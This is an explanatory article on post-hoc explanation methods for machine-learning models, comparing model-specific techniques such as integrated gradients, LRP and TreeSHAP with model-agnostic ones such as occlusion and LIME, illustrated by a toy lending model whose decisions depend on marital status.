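# Post-hoc explanations of machine-learning models: model-specific and model-agnostic methods, and how human bias affects the choice among them

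## What a post-hoc explanation is, and where choices enter

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output, or of how the model behaves in general. It comes from a procedure run after training and separate from the prediction itself. People need these explanations mostly because the models are so large. A neural network may carry out millions of multiplications to turn a scan into a diagnosis or an application form into a credit score, too many for a person to follow. Researchers in explainable AI therefore run a second computation on the trained model and give the result to doctors, loan officers, auditors or the model's developers.

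The second computation is separate from the model, so two analysts can apply different procedures to the same model's prediction and get different explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for models that examine tissue samples, points out that the explanation comes from the method, not the model, and may misrepresent what happens inside the model.

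### A small lending model

A toy example has the advantage that everyone can see the right answer. Suppose a bank scores applicants on three features, each 1 if present and 0 if not: a for steady income, b for being married, c for long residence. The score is

f = 0.7 × min(1, a + b) + 0.2 × c

and the bank approves the loan when f is at least 0.5. The term min(1, a + b) reaches 1 as soon as the applicant has either a steady income or a spouse, and having both adds nothing. One applicant has all three features, scores 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9, and gets the loan.

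Applicants with neither a steady income nor a spouse score 0 or 0.2, and the bank refuses them. Everyone else scores 0.7 or 0.9 and is approved, so the true decision rule is "a or b". Long residence raises the score but never changes a decision. Marriage should not decide whether someone gets a loan, but here it does for applicants without a steady income. A good explanation would reveal this flaw.

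### Readable models and explained models

One response to unreadable models is to build readable ones. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists linear regression, decision trees and if-then rules among the models that are interpretable by design, meaning that the training algorithm searches only among readable models. The lending model belongs in this group because anyone who has the formula can work out every decision by hand. It needs post-hoc explanation only when the analyst lacks the formula, which is effectively the usual situation with larger models.

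*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it, and warned that the division is not absolute. According to *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), researchers disagree about whether black boxes (models whose workings nobody can read) can be explained. Those who build readable models believe that only models designed to be explained can be, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. Those who work on post-hoc methods believe that black boxes can be explained, though perhaps with great difficulty, and that they will be more widely applicable.

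*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument for rejecting post-hoc methods. An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept much the same premise, that an explanation approximates the model and so loses information and will not match it for some inputs. They draw the milder conclusion that researchers should stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and measure how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs.

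Rudin's argument is strongest against an explanation meant to cover the whole model. The rule "Approve if steady income or married" matches the lending model's decisions on all eight possible applicants, so a bank that had it could discard the formula. The statement that the applicant with all three features would have got the loan even without the long residence is also exactly true, but it covers only one person and one change, so it could not replace the formula.

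Designing a model to be readable doesn't guarantee that people can understand it either. Some researchers considered attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that set how much each word contributes to the processing of the others, inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that claims of inherent interpretability need testing like any other claim. A regression with hundreds of coefficients is also hardly readable in practice. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that even a plain linear regression needs some explanation for a person to understand its coefficients.

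### Scope and form

An explanation is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it concerns the model's behaviour overall. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the rejection of a particular loan application as a case for local explanation, and suggest that global explanation suits scientific work or the detection of bias. The lending model supports their point about bias, because its global rule includes marriage, while a local explanation for the applicant with all three features might omit it.

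Explanations also differ in form. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one prediction. For the same applicant, the numbers might be 0.35 for steady income, 0.35 for marriage and 0.2 for long residence, which add up to the score of 0.9. An anchor is a rule about a few features such that, when the rule is met, the prediction nearly always stays the same even if the other features vary. Here, "steady income, therefore approve" is an anchor without exceptions. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input, by a stated measure, that would have changed the prediction. The bank would refuse this applicant only if they were unmarried and had no steady income, so the counterfactual must change both features. A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one, either near one input or overall. A decision tree with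 two questions would be enough to imitate the bank's decisions.

These explanations can all be correct and still give a reader different information. The anchor, for example, omits marriage, which the counterfactual has to include. The explanations also differ in directness. *Methods Overview* notes that a counterfactual faithfully reflects the model's raw predictions (anyone can check it by submitting the changed input), whereas an attribution is itself a kind of model on top of the model, so it may be less suitable for high-stakes justification.

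### Access to the model

A model-specific method uses the internals of one class of models, such as a neural network's activations or gradients (how fast the output changes as each input changes), or the branching structure of decision trees. A model-agnostic method only submits inputs and reads outputs. LIME, which fits a small linear model to approximate the original model near one input, is model-agnostic. So are methods that estimate Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features using a formula from game theory.

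*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability for language models, notes that model-agnostic methods cannot explain a model's internal mechanisms, but that a regulator can apply the same method to any number of models. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, describe a similar trade-off in scientific research. Model-agnostic importance scores mean the same thing across model families, so a researcher can check whether several different models give the same features high scores, but model-specific scores are typically easier to study mathematically.

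A method can be both post-hoc and model-specific, because "post-hoc" describes when the explanation is produced and "model-specific" describes the access to the model it requires. Allen and colleagues give two examples, importance scores for trees and guided backpropagation, which passes importance back through the layers of a neural network. Both need the model's internals and work on a model that has finished training. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a taxonomy of the field, likewise lists both model-agnostic techniques and techniques for particular classes of model under post-hoc explanation.

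Some texts imply that a method cannot be both post-hoc and model-specific. The LMU Munich lecture slides *Dimensions of Interpretability* have the heading "Intrinsic vs. model-agnostic" and pair readable models with model-specific methods and black boxes with model-agnostic ones. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) calls model-agnostic methods "these post-hoc methods" and illustrates model-specific ones with the weights of a linear model and the cut-offs of a decision tree. However, its table of model-specific methods includes Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which analysts apply to neural networks after training. One source of this division may be an older edition of Molnar's textbook, whose chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* contrasts readable models with "post hoc (and model-agnostic)" methods and classes the interpretation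 of readable models as model-specific by definition.

Most model-agnostic methods are post-hoc, but not all post-hoc methods are model-agnostic. A gradient heat map, for example, is post-hoc but model-specific. A doctor who thinks it isn't post-hoc may assume that it comes straight from the model, and so fail to question the second computation that produced it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and forward simulation

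Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The true reason for a prediction is usually unknown, because the models that most need explaining are those people can't interpret directly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore object to using human ratings to measure faithfulness. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility instead. They worry about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. The worst case may be an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful.

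In the lending model, one explanation can sound more plausible than another without being more faithful. "Approved for steady income" sounds right, and "approved for being married" sounds like a mistake or wrongdoing. But the formula treats a and b identically, so the two explanations are equally faithful for an applicant who has both.

The related term fidelity is used in more than one sense. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, compared fifteen surveys of the field and grouped fidelity and faithfulness as a single criterion; they found no agreed threshold for an acceptable level of it. In a narrower sense, which Jacovi and Goldberg also describe, fidelity is the rate at which a surrogate reproduces the model's decisions. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity in this sense without being faithful. Suppose every married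 applicant in the bank's records also has a steady income. Then "approve if steady income" matches the model on every record but omits marriage, which the formula uses.

Forward simulation is a test in which a person uses explanations to predict a model's output. In the basic set-up Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, the person sees an input and an explanation and must give the model's answer, even if it is wrong. The main measure in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), a preregistered experiment, was the share of 20 test trials on which a participant correctly predicted the AI's decision. The assumption is that someone who beats chance must have understood part of the decision rule, if background knowledge and visual intuition are no help.

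Experimenters can easily spoil a test of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) notes that many explanations reveal the answer (LIME comes with a predicted probability), and that three earlier studies tested people on the same examples used as explanations. The choice of test cases also matters. A person who believes that steady income alone decides loans will predict the lending model correctly for every applicant except a married one without steady income. If the experimenter leaves such applicants out, the person gets a perfect score despite the mistaken belief.

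### The four points of choice

The explanation of a trained model that a reader sees depends on four choices: the method, its settings, the rule a search uses to rank its candidates, and which of the results a person picks.

Choosing a method often also determines the form of the explanation, which limits what it can show, as with the anchor that omits marriage and the counterfactual that has to include it. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) point out in *Explanation Bias is a Product* that even attribution methods may give very different explanations of the same input, because each method has its own biases.

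Settings are easier to overlook. Many methods work by removing features, but a formula needs a value for every feature, so the analyst has to supply a replacement, such as zero or a value drawn from other applicants. Different replacements can lead to different explanations, even when every calculation is correct. If the analyst replaces steady income and marriage with zeros in the lending model, the score falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the two features look decisive. If the analyst instead uses pairs of values drawn from past applicants, and nine in ten of those applicants had at least one of the two features, the average score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83, and the same features hardly seem to matter.

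In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort the choices behind attribution methods into five kinds: what the absence of a feature means, which reference input to compare with, what path to follow from it to the actual input, how to distribute the changed inputs around the actual input, and what quantity to conserve when passing credit back through a network. Not every method involves all five. Their central claim is that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they provide a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

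A method that searches for an explanation needs a ranking rule. The program makes many perturbations, which are copies of the input with some features removed or replaced, and keeps the candidate explanation that ranks highest. The lending model returns 0.7 if only steady income or only marriage is kept and the other features are set to zero. Keeping long residence with either one restores the original score of 0.9. If the rule ranks sets of features by closeness to the original score, the smallest top-ranked sets include long residence, even though it never changes a decision. If the rule ranks them by how few features still secure approval, steady income and marriage tie for first.

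When explanations tie, a person has to choose between them, and people seldom choose at random. A loan officer who expects income to decide loans tends to favour "steady income", though nothing in the formula supports that preference. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, accept or favour what agrees with a prior belief. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) addresses the worry that this bias will lead people to draw overconfident conclusions from unreliable explanations. It replies that human experts are prone to the same bias in their own judgements, and argues for refining and systematically validating explanations rather than abandoning them. That seems fair, but validation can reintroduce the bias when it relies on people's preferences. In "binary forced choice", one of the evaluation tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim list, people see two explanations and pick the one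 they find better.

The model, the method, its settings, the random seeds and the ranking rule together make up an explanation specification. A second analyst who has the specification can rerun it and get the same two tied candidates. The specification doesn't record the officer's preference for steady income. The officer's explanation is still true, because the applicant did have a steady income and it was enough for the loan, but it gives nobody a reason to ask whether marriage would also have been enough.

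## Model-specific methods: explaining from a model's internals

An analyst with access to the bank's model, and not only its outputs, can look for the influence of marital status in the calculations that produce an applicant's score. Most model-specific methods start from a single prediction and work backwards to the features.

### Gradients and saturation

The simplest method uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each feature. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients, so one forward pass (running the model to get the score) and one backward pass give a number for every feature. Using these numbers as an explanation goes back to papers from 2010 and 2013, which are the starting point for *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). For an image, the usual output is a saliency map, which colours each pixel by the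 size of its gradient.

A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's gradient by its value. This follows the practice for linear models, where a feature's coefficient times its value is exactly what the feature adds to the score.

The lending model's features are all 0 or 1, but its formula also accepts values in between, so it has gradients. For the applicant with all three features, a + b is 2, and min(1, a + b) stays at 1 if either a or b changes slightly. The gradient is therefore (0, 0, 0.2) for income, marriage and residence. Gradient times input gives the same numbers because every feature is 1. Both methods assign a nonzero value only to long residence, the only feature that can't change a decision.

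This problem is called saturation. A function saturates when an input has already had its effect and increasing it further no longer changes the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a one-neuron network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. The first term of the lending model is this function multiplied by 0.7, with a + b in place of x.

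The zeros are correct. A slightly lower income wouldn't change this applicant's score, and neither would losing the income altogether, as long as the applicant stayed married. But it would be wrong to conclude that income and marriage didn't matter, because the applicant wouldn't get the loan if they lost both.

Gradient times input can also give a refused applicant the same explanation as an approved one. For example, the bank refuses an applicant with long residence but no steady income or spouse, whose score is 0.2. The plain gradient is (0.7, 0.7, 0.2), which correctly points to the two features that would help. Both features have the value 0, so multiplying by the input leaves (0, 0, 0.2), the same result as for the approved applicant.

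SmoothGrad, a popular refinement, averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. This makes saliency maps less speckled, but it helps with saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies to where the function's output still changes. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each feature, a + b would fall below 1 in only about one copy in 5,000.

### Integrated gradients

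Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The analyst chooses a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features, and draws a straight line from it to the actual input x. The method averages each feature's gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

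Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the lending model with a baseline of all zeros, every feature has the value α at point α along the line, so a + b is 2α. The first term rises until the halfway point, so the gradients for income and marriage are 0.7 each up to there and zero afterward. They average 0.35 each over the whole line. The gradient for residence is 0.2 throughout, so the attribution is (0.35, 0.35, 0.2).

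These numbers add up to 0.9, the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's score of 0. This property, called completeness, always holds because adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. It also provides a check on the computation, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps. With five equal steps, income and marriage in the lending model get only 0.28 each and the total is 0.76, so five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

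Completeness doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. If the path raises income from 0 to 1 before raising marriage, income gets 0.7 and marriage gets nothing, and the sum is still 0.9. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features that play the same role and have the same values. They acknowledge that averaging over several paths can also do this. For example, if a model returns the smaller of two numbers and the input goes from (0, 0) to (1, 3), the straight line gives all the credit to the first number, while averaging the two paths that change one number at a time gives each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

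The attribution for the lending model now includes marriage, which is an improvement. But residence still gets 0.2, because the method explains the score and long residence raises the score. Explaining the decision directly wouldn't help. The decision jumps from refusal to approval at a score of 0.5 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### The choice of baseline

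Integrated gradients explains a prediction by comparing the input with a baseline, so its attributions depend on the baseline. Every row below uses the same applicant and model.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Income | Marriage | Residence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the features | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Long residence only | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Marriage only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
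| Every feature at 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last two rows, a + b is already 1 at the baseline, so the whole line lies in the saturated region and the problem with plain gradients comes back. The baseline of 0.5 hides both features that decide loans. It also describes an impossible applicant, since a person either has a spouse or doesn't, though it may look like a sensible average if half of all applicants have each feature.

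Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image. The second condition is needed because someone could alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the alterations. Under this advice, the bank would use the all-zero applicant as its baseline. A zero baseline works less well where zero is informative. The formula multiplies by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline every black pixel gets zero attribution, even if the model relies on it.

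Another method, expected gradients, averages attributions over many baselines drawn from real data. Suppose, as before, that nine in ten past applicants had a steady income, a spouse or both. Income and marriage each get 0.35 when the baseline is an applicant with neither, and zero otherwise, so each averages 0.035. This correctly describes how the applicant differs from typical applicants, but an auditor looking for reliance on marriage could easily overlook such a small number.

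### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, dates from 2015 and takes a different route backwards. It treats the output as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it down through the network, one layer at a time, until it reaches the features. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its governing principle as conservation: in every layer, the contributions of the neurons add up to the prediction. How a layer divides the relevance depends on a rule for that type of layer. For ordinary layers a common choice is the epsilon rule:

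Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ ± ε)

Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is input i's contribution to that neuron, which is the input's value times the connecting weight. Each neuron distributes its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The small number ε has the same sign as the sum and prevents division by zero.

LRP needs a network, so the analyst first has to write the lending formula as one. There is more than one way to do it:

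Network 1: f = 0.7 − 0.7 × ReLU(1 − a − b) + 0.2 × c

Network 2: f = 0.7 × ReLU(a + b) − 0.7 × ReLU(a + b − 1) + 0.2 × c

Both return the same score for every applicant. In Network 1, the single ReLU neuron has the value 0 for our applicant and contributes nothing. The rule as written ignores constants such as the leading 0.7, so residence receives the entire relevance of 0.9. In Network 2, the two neurons contribute 1.4 and −0.7, and each divides its share equally between income and marriage. Income ends up with 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35, marriage gets the same, and residence gets 0.2. One network thus yields (0, 0, 0.9) and the other (0.35, 0.35, 0.2), for the same function and the same person. (If constants may also take relevance, both networks give the three features (0, 0, 0.2), and the other 0.7 goes to the constants.)

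Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP for this reason. They argue for implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, and show with counterexamples that LRP violates it. Gradients satisfy it because they depend only on how the output responds to the input. Sarpong and Commey nevertheless list LRP as implementation-invariant under its standard rules, a claim the counterexamples seem to refute.

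Whether the violation matters depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer who wants to know how this particular network reached its answer may accept an attribution that varies with the network's internal structure. A regulator asking whether the bank relies on marital status has more reason to worry, because the bank could change the attribution by rewriting the network without changing any of its decisions.

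### Relevance inside large language models

Large language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers multiply computed quantities together as well as adding them. The original LRP rules did not cover this multiplication. AttnLRP, a 2024 extension, divides the relevance of a product equally between the two factors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule, too, breaks implementation invariance, using the example 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The three numbers receive relevance 6, 6 and 12 when the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). In both cases, setting any one of the numbers to zero removes the full 24.

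You and colleagues also compared AttnLRP with an older variant that treats attention weights as fixed and passes no relevance through them. On BERT, a 2018 language model that they trained to classify reviews, the older variant's scores better matched the effect of removing one word at a time. AttnLRP had done better in earlier tests that insert or delete many words in order of importance. Anyone who calls one variant more faithful therefore needs to say which test they used.

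*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies AttnLRP in a more realistic setting, to mistakes that open language models made on four standard benchmarks. The researchers collected 926 failures in instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with software tools. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word). Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked the cases where at least two of them agreed. The researchers then looked for a replacement token that would set the model back on a correct course. They found a usable pair of tokens for between 17% and 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. Finally, they attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the input tokens, to explain why the model scored the wrong token above the right one.

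Masking an average of about two of the highest-ranked input tokens was enough to stop the model from making its error. This is fairly strong evidence that the attributions picked out tokens the model relied on, because the test changed the input and measured the effect on the output. However, it covers only failures with a clean pair, in models with fewer than eight billion parameters, which are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

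The same study's account of why the models failed is less well supported. In one case, a user asked for a travel plan without commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction counted against writing a comma in a larger model but not in this one. Tan and colleagues call this underweighting relevant tokens and found it to be the most common pattern on all four benchmarks. The reading is natural, but it depends on someone first deciding which tokens were relevant. Two of the researchers verified the readings independently, which guards against careless mistakes more than against expectations they shared.

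Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained. In one, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Knowing which input tokens mattered doesn't help much here, because the mistake is in how the model did the calculation.

Attribution can also target components inside the model. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compared gradient times input, integrated gradients, AttnLRP and several other methods on a benchmark for finding the components that a language model needs for a task. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked components, replaces the activations of the rest with those from a different input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. A method that learns its ranking through training beat all the others, but it had an advantage because it was trained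 to maximise the same preference that the benchmark measures. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a large gradient as proof that a component caused the output.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for image models, gives up fine detail for a map of regions. It works on convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector, or channel, produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly its pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps Aₖ of the last such layer and the score y of one class, say "cat", and computes

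αₖ = the average of ∂y/∂Aₖ over all positions

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ)

The weight αₖ estimates how much channel k matters for "cat". Suppose two channels have weights of 0.5 and −0.25. At a position where their values are 4 and 2, the map shows 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Where their values are 0 and 4, the sum is −1, which ReLU changes to 0 because the method keeps only evidence for the class. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the map was a 14 × 14 grid, which software then enlarged to the size of the image.

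Selvaraju and colleagues tested the maps by drawing a box around the brightest region and comparing it with the object's true position. For the network's top prediction, Grad-CAM failed on 56.5% of images and a saliency map on 61.1%. This test measures how well a map finds objects, which reflects faithfulness only if the network relies on the object itself. In a butterfly image from Sundararajan and colleagues, the attributions also fell on the surrounding leaves. If the network did use the leaves, a faithful map would highlight them and score worse on this test.

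As a more direct test, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, trained a network that could not use the lower part of any image. Grad-CAM and most related methods still gave positive scores there. This can happen because averaging gives each channel one weight for the whole image, so a channel that matters at the top raises the score wherever its pattern occurs, even where its gradient is zero. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies by the gradient at each position instead of the average, which avoids this error but gives a less smooth map.

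### TreeSHAP

Gradients are useless for explaining decision trees because a tree's output is constant between its thresholds, which makes the gradient zero nearly everywhere. TreeSHAP instead uses the tree's branches to compute Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could become known. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) introduced the algorithm.

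Shapley values are hard to compute directly because the calculation in principle needs the model's expected output for every subset of features, and thirty features have about a billion subsets. Where a tree splits on a feature in the subset, the calculation follows the applicant's branch. Where it splits on any other feature, the calculation follows both branches, weighted by how many training cases went each way. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes a shortcut that makes a single pass down the tree, tracking what proportion of all subsets reaches each leaf. It keeps a separate count for each subset size because the Shapley formula weights subsets by size. If a model adds the outputs of several trees, its Shapley values are the sums of those for the individual trees.

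According to *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), the direct method takes time proportional to T × L × M × 2ᴹ, for T trees with L leaves each and M features. TreeSHAP takes time proportional to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the trees. With 30 features and a depth of six, the direct method takes about 900 million times as long, ignoring constant factors. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² factor to D.

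The lending model can be written as two small trees. The first checks for a steady income and, if there is none, for marriage. It returns 0.7 if it finds either and 0 otherwise. The second returns 0.2 for long residence and 0 otherwise. Suppose that of 100 past applicants, 60 had a steady income, 30 were married but had no steady income, and 10 had neither, and that half of the 100 had long residence. The first tree's expected output for a new applicant is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Learning that our applicant has a steady income raises it by 0.07, and then learning that the applicant is married adds nothing. If we learn about the marriage first, it adds the 0.07 and income adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives income and marriage 0.035 each. Residence gets 0.1, the difference between the second tree's output of 0.2 and its expected output of 0.1.

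Residence ranks first, and these values are exact in the sense that the algorithm computes them without sampling error. Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP has two versions, which disagree when features are correlated. One uses the training counts stored in the tree and the other uses a separate reference dataset, so each computes exact values under a different definition.

### What internal access buys and costs

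The most obvious gain is speed. Removing features one at a time takes a forward pass for each feature. The long tool-use tasks that Tan and colleagues studied averaged 12,374 input tokens, so explaining one error would take more than 12,000 runs of the model. Computing relevance scores for all the tokens takes one backward pass.

Internal access also shows where in the model something happens. In one of Tan and colleagues' cases, the model should have started its answer with a pair of angle brackets but wrote "First". The input scores alone didn't make clear why. Following relevance through the layers showed that the brackets were briefly ahead at layer 16, but "First" gained more in the later layers and overtook them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) also tested graphs, of its own design, which improved on simpler attributions from the same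 five underlying methods by an average of 11%, with gains in all 40 faithfulness tests on two models with eight billion parameters.

Developers can use attributions to find faults in a model. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a chemistry network, several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This made them suspect a fault, and when they inspected the network, they found that a design flaw made it treat atoms alike if they had the same type and the same kinds of bonds. Using attributions to spot a possible fault and then inspecting the network to confirm it is probably the safest way to use these methods.

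The main drawback of these methods is that they don't work on a model behind an interface, which is often all that a customer, journalist or regulator has. The term "model-agnostic" sometimes obscures this. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) uses it for a version of LRP that follows the graph of elementary operations that training software records. Researchers needn't write rules for each architecture, but they still need access to the graph.

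Model-specific methods also make it hard to compare models with different architectures. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found that LRP was the most faithful of the methods tested on every model of gene activity, as measured by masking the highest-ranked genes. However, the researchers had to choose propagation rules separately for each model, so a difference between two models' attributions may partly reflect the rules. The problem is worse when the method itself has to change. A bank that replaces a neural network with a set of trees must also replace integrated gradients with something like TreeSHAP. If the credit for marriage then falls, the bank can't tell from the numbers whether the new model relies less on marriage. In the lending example, the credit falls from 0.35 to 0.035 even though the model makes exactly the same decisions as before.

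## Model-agnostic methods: explaining from inputs and outputs alone

A refused customer or a journalist can't see the bank's formula, but may be able to submit invented applications and note the scores. Three yes-or-no features allow only eight different applications. With zero as the replacement value for a removed feature, the applicant who has all three features gives these scores:

| Features kept | Score |
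|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Income | 0.7 |
| Marriage | 0.7 |
| Residence | 0.2 |
| Income and marriage | 0.7 |
| Income and residence | 0.9 |
| Marriage and residence | 0.9 |
| All three | 0.9 |

Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all work from numbers like these, but can give the applicant different explanations because they use different rows of the table or weight the rows differently.

### Occlusion

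Occlusion removes one feature at a time and records how far the output falls:

φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

Sarpong and Commey credit the method to Zeiler and Fergus, who slid a patch across an image and recorded the change in the prediction at each position. The method needs one run of the model on the original input and one more for each feature.

Removing income alone or marriage alone leaves the applicant's score at 0.9. Removing long residence alone lowers it to 0.7, so occlusion assigns 0 to income, 0 to marriage and 0.2 to residence. Gradient times input gave the same misleading numbers.

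Removing income and marriage together would expose the problem, because the score would drop to 0.2. An analyst who suspects this pair can test it with one more query. Otherwise, they have to try every pair, and 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It removes several features at once and summarises the results with a surrogate model. The procedure has five steps:

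1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, each either present or absent. For a text these are words, and for an image they are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make perturbations by removing random sets of these parts.
3. Submit each perturbation to the model and record the output.
4. Give each perturbation a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original input.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a few features. Its coefficients are the explanation.

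In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the perturbations z. The squared term is the surrogate's error on a perturbation, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make the penalty infinite if the surrogate uses more than K features, where K is a number the analyst picks. Solving this exactly is impractical, so their program first selects K features with the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak coefficients to zero, and then fits those features by ordinary weighted least squares. The weight is

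π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is the distance between the original input and the perturbation, and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation attributed one prediction to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. Ribeiro and colleagues checked the training data and found that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of which were in the "Atheism" class. The method was attractive because it could expose this kind of problem without anyone needing to know what kind of classifier it was.

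LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the readable parts it is given, such as patches of an image. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. A list of patches can't explain that label, because no single patch is responsible for the tone. A linear surrogate also can't describe a model that is strongly non-linear even close to the input, though the analyst can measure the surrogate's error on the perturbations and report it.

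### How the kernel width reverses an explanation

The lending model is small enough that we can fit LIME's surrogate to all eight applications, without random sampling or a limit on the number of features. If D is straight-line distance, D² is the number of removed features, so each removal multiplies an application's weight by q = exp(−1/σ²). The original application has weight 1, an application with one feature removed has weight q, and the empty application has weight q³.

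With these weights, the presence of one feature is uncorrelated with the presence of another, so the coefficient for income is the weighted average score with income minus the weighted average without it. Income adds 0.7 when marriage is absent and nothing when it is present. Marriage is absent in a fraction q/(1 + q) of the weighted applications, so the coefficients for income and marriage are each 0.7 × q/(1 + q). The coefficient for residence is always 0.2.

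| q | σ | Income | Marriage | Residence | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.2 | Residence |
| 0.4 | 1.04 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Three-way tie |
| 0.7 | 1.67 | 0.288 | 0.288 | 0.2 | Income and marriage |
| 1 | No limit | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2 | Income and marriage |

Residence ranks first when q is below 0.4, and income and marriage rank first when it is above 0.4. If the analyst limits the surrogate to one feature, a narrow kernel produces the explanation "long residence". Every row uses the same model, applicant and eight scores.

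All four rows are calculated correctly. As q approaches 0, LIME uses only the smallest changes to the application and gives the same result as occlusion. At q = 1, it weights all eight applications equally. The analyst has to decide how different an application can be and still count as evidence about this one, and no choice is obviously right.

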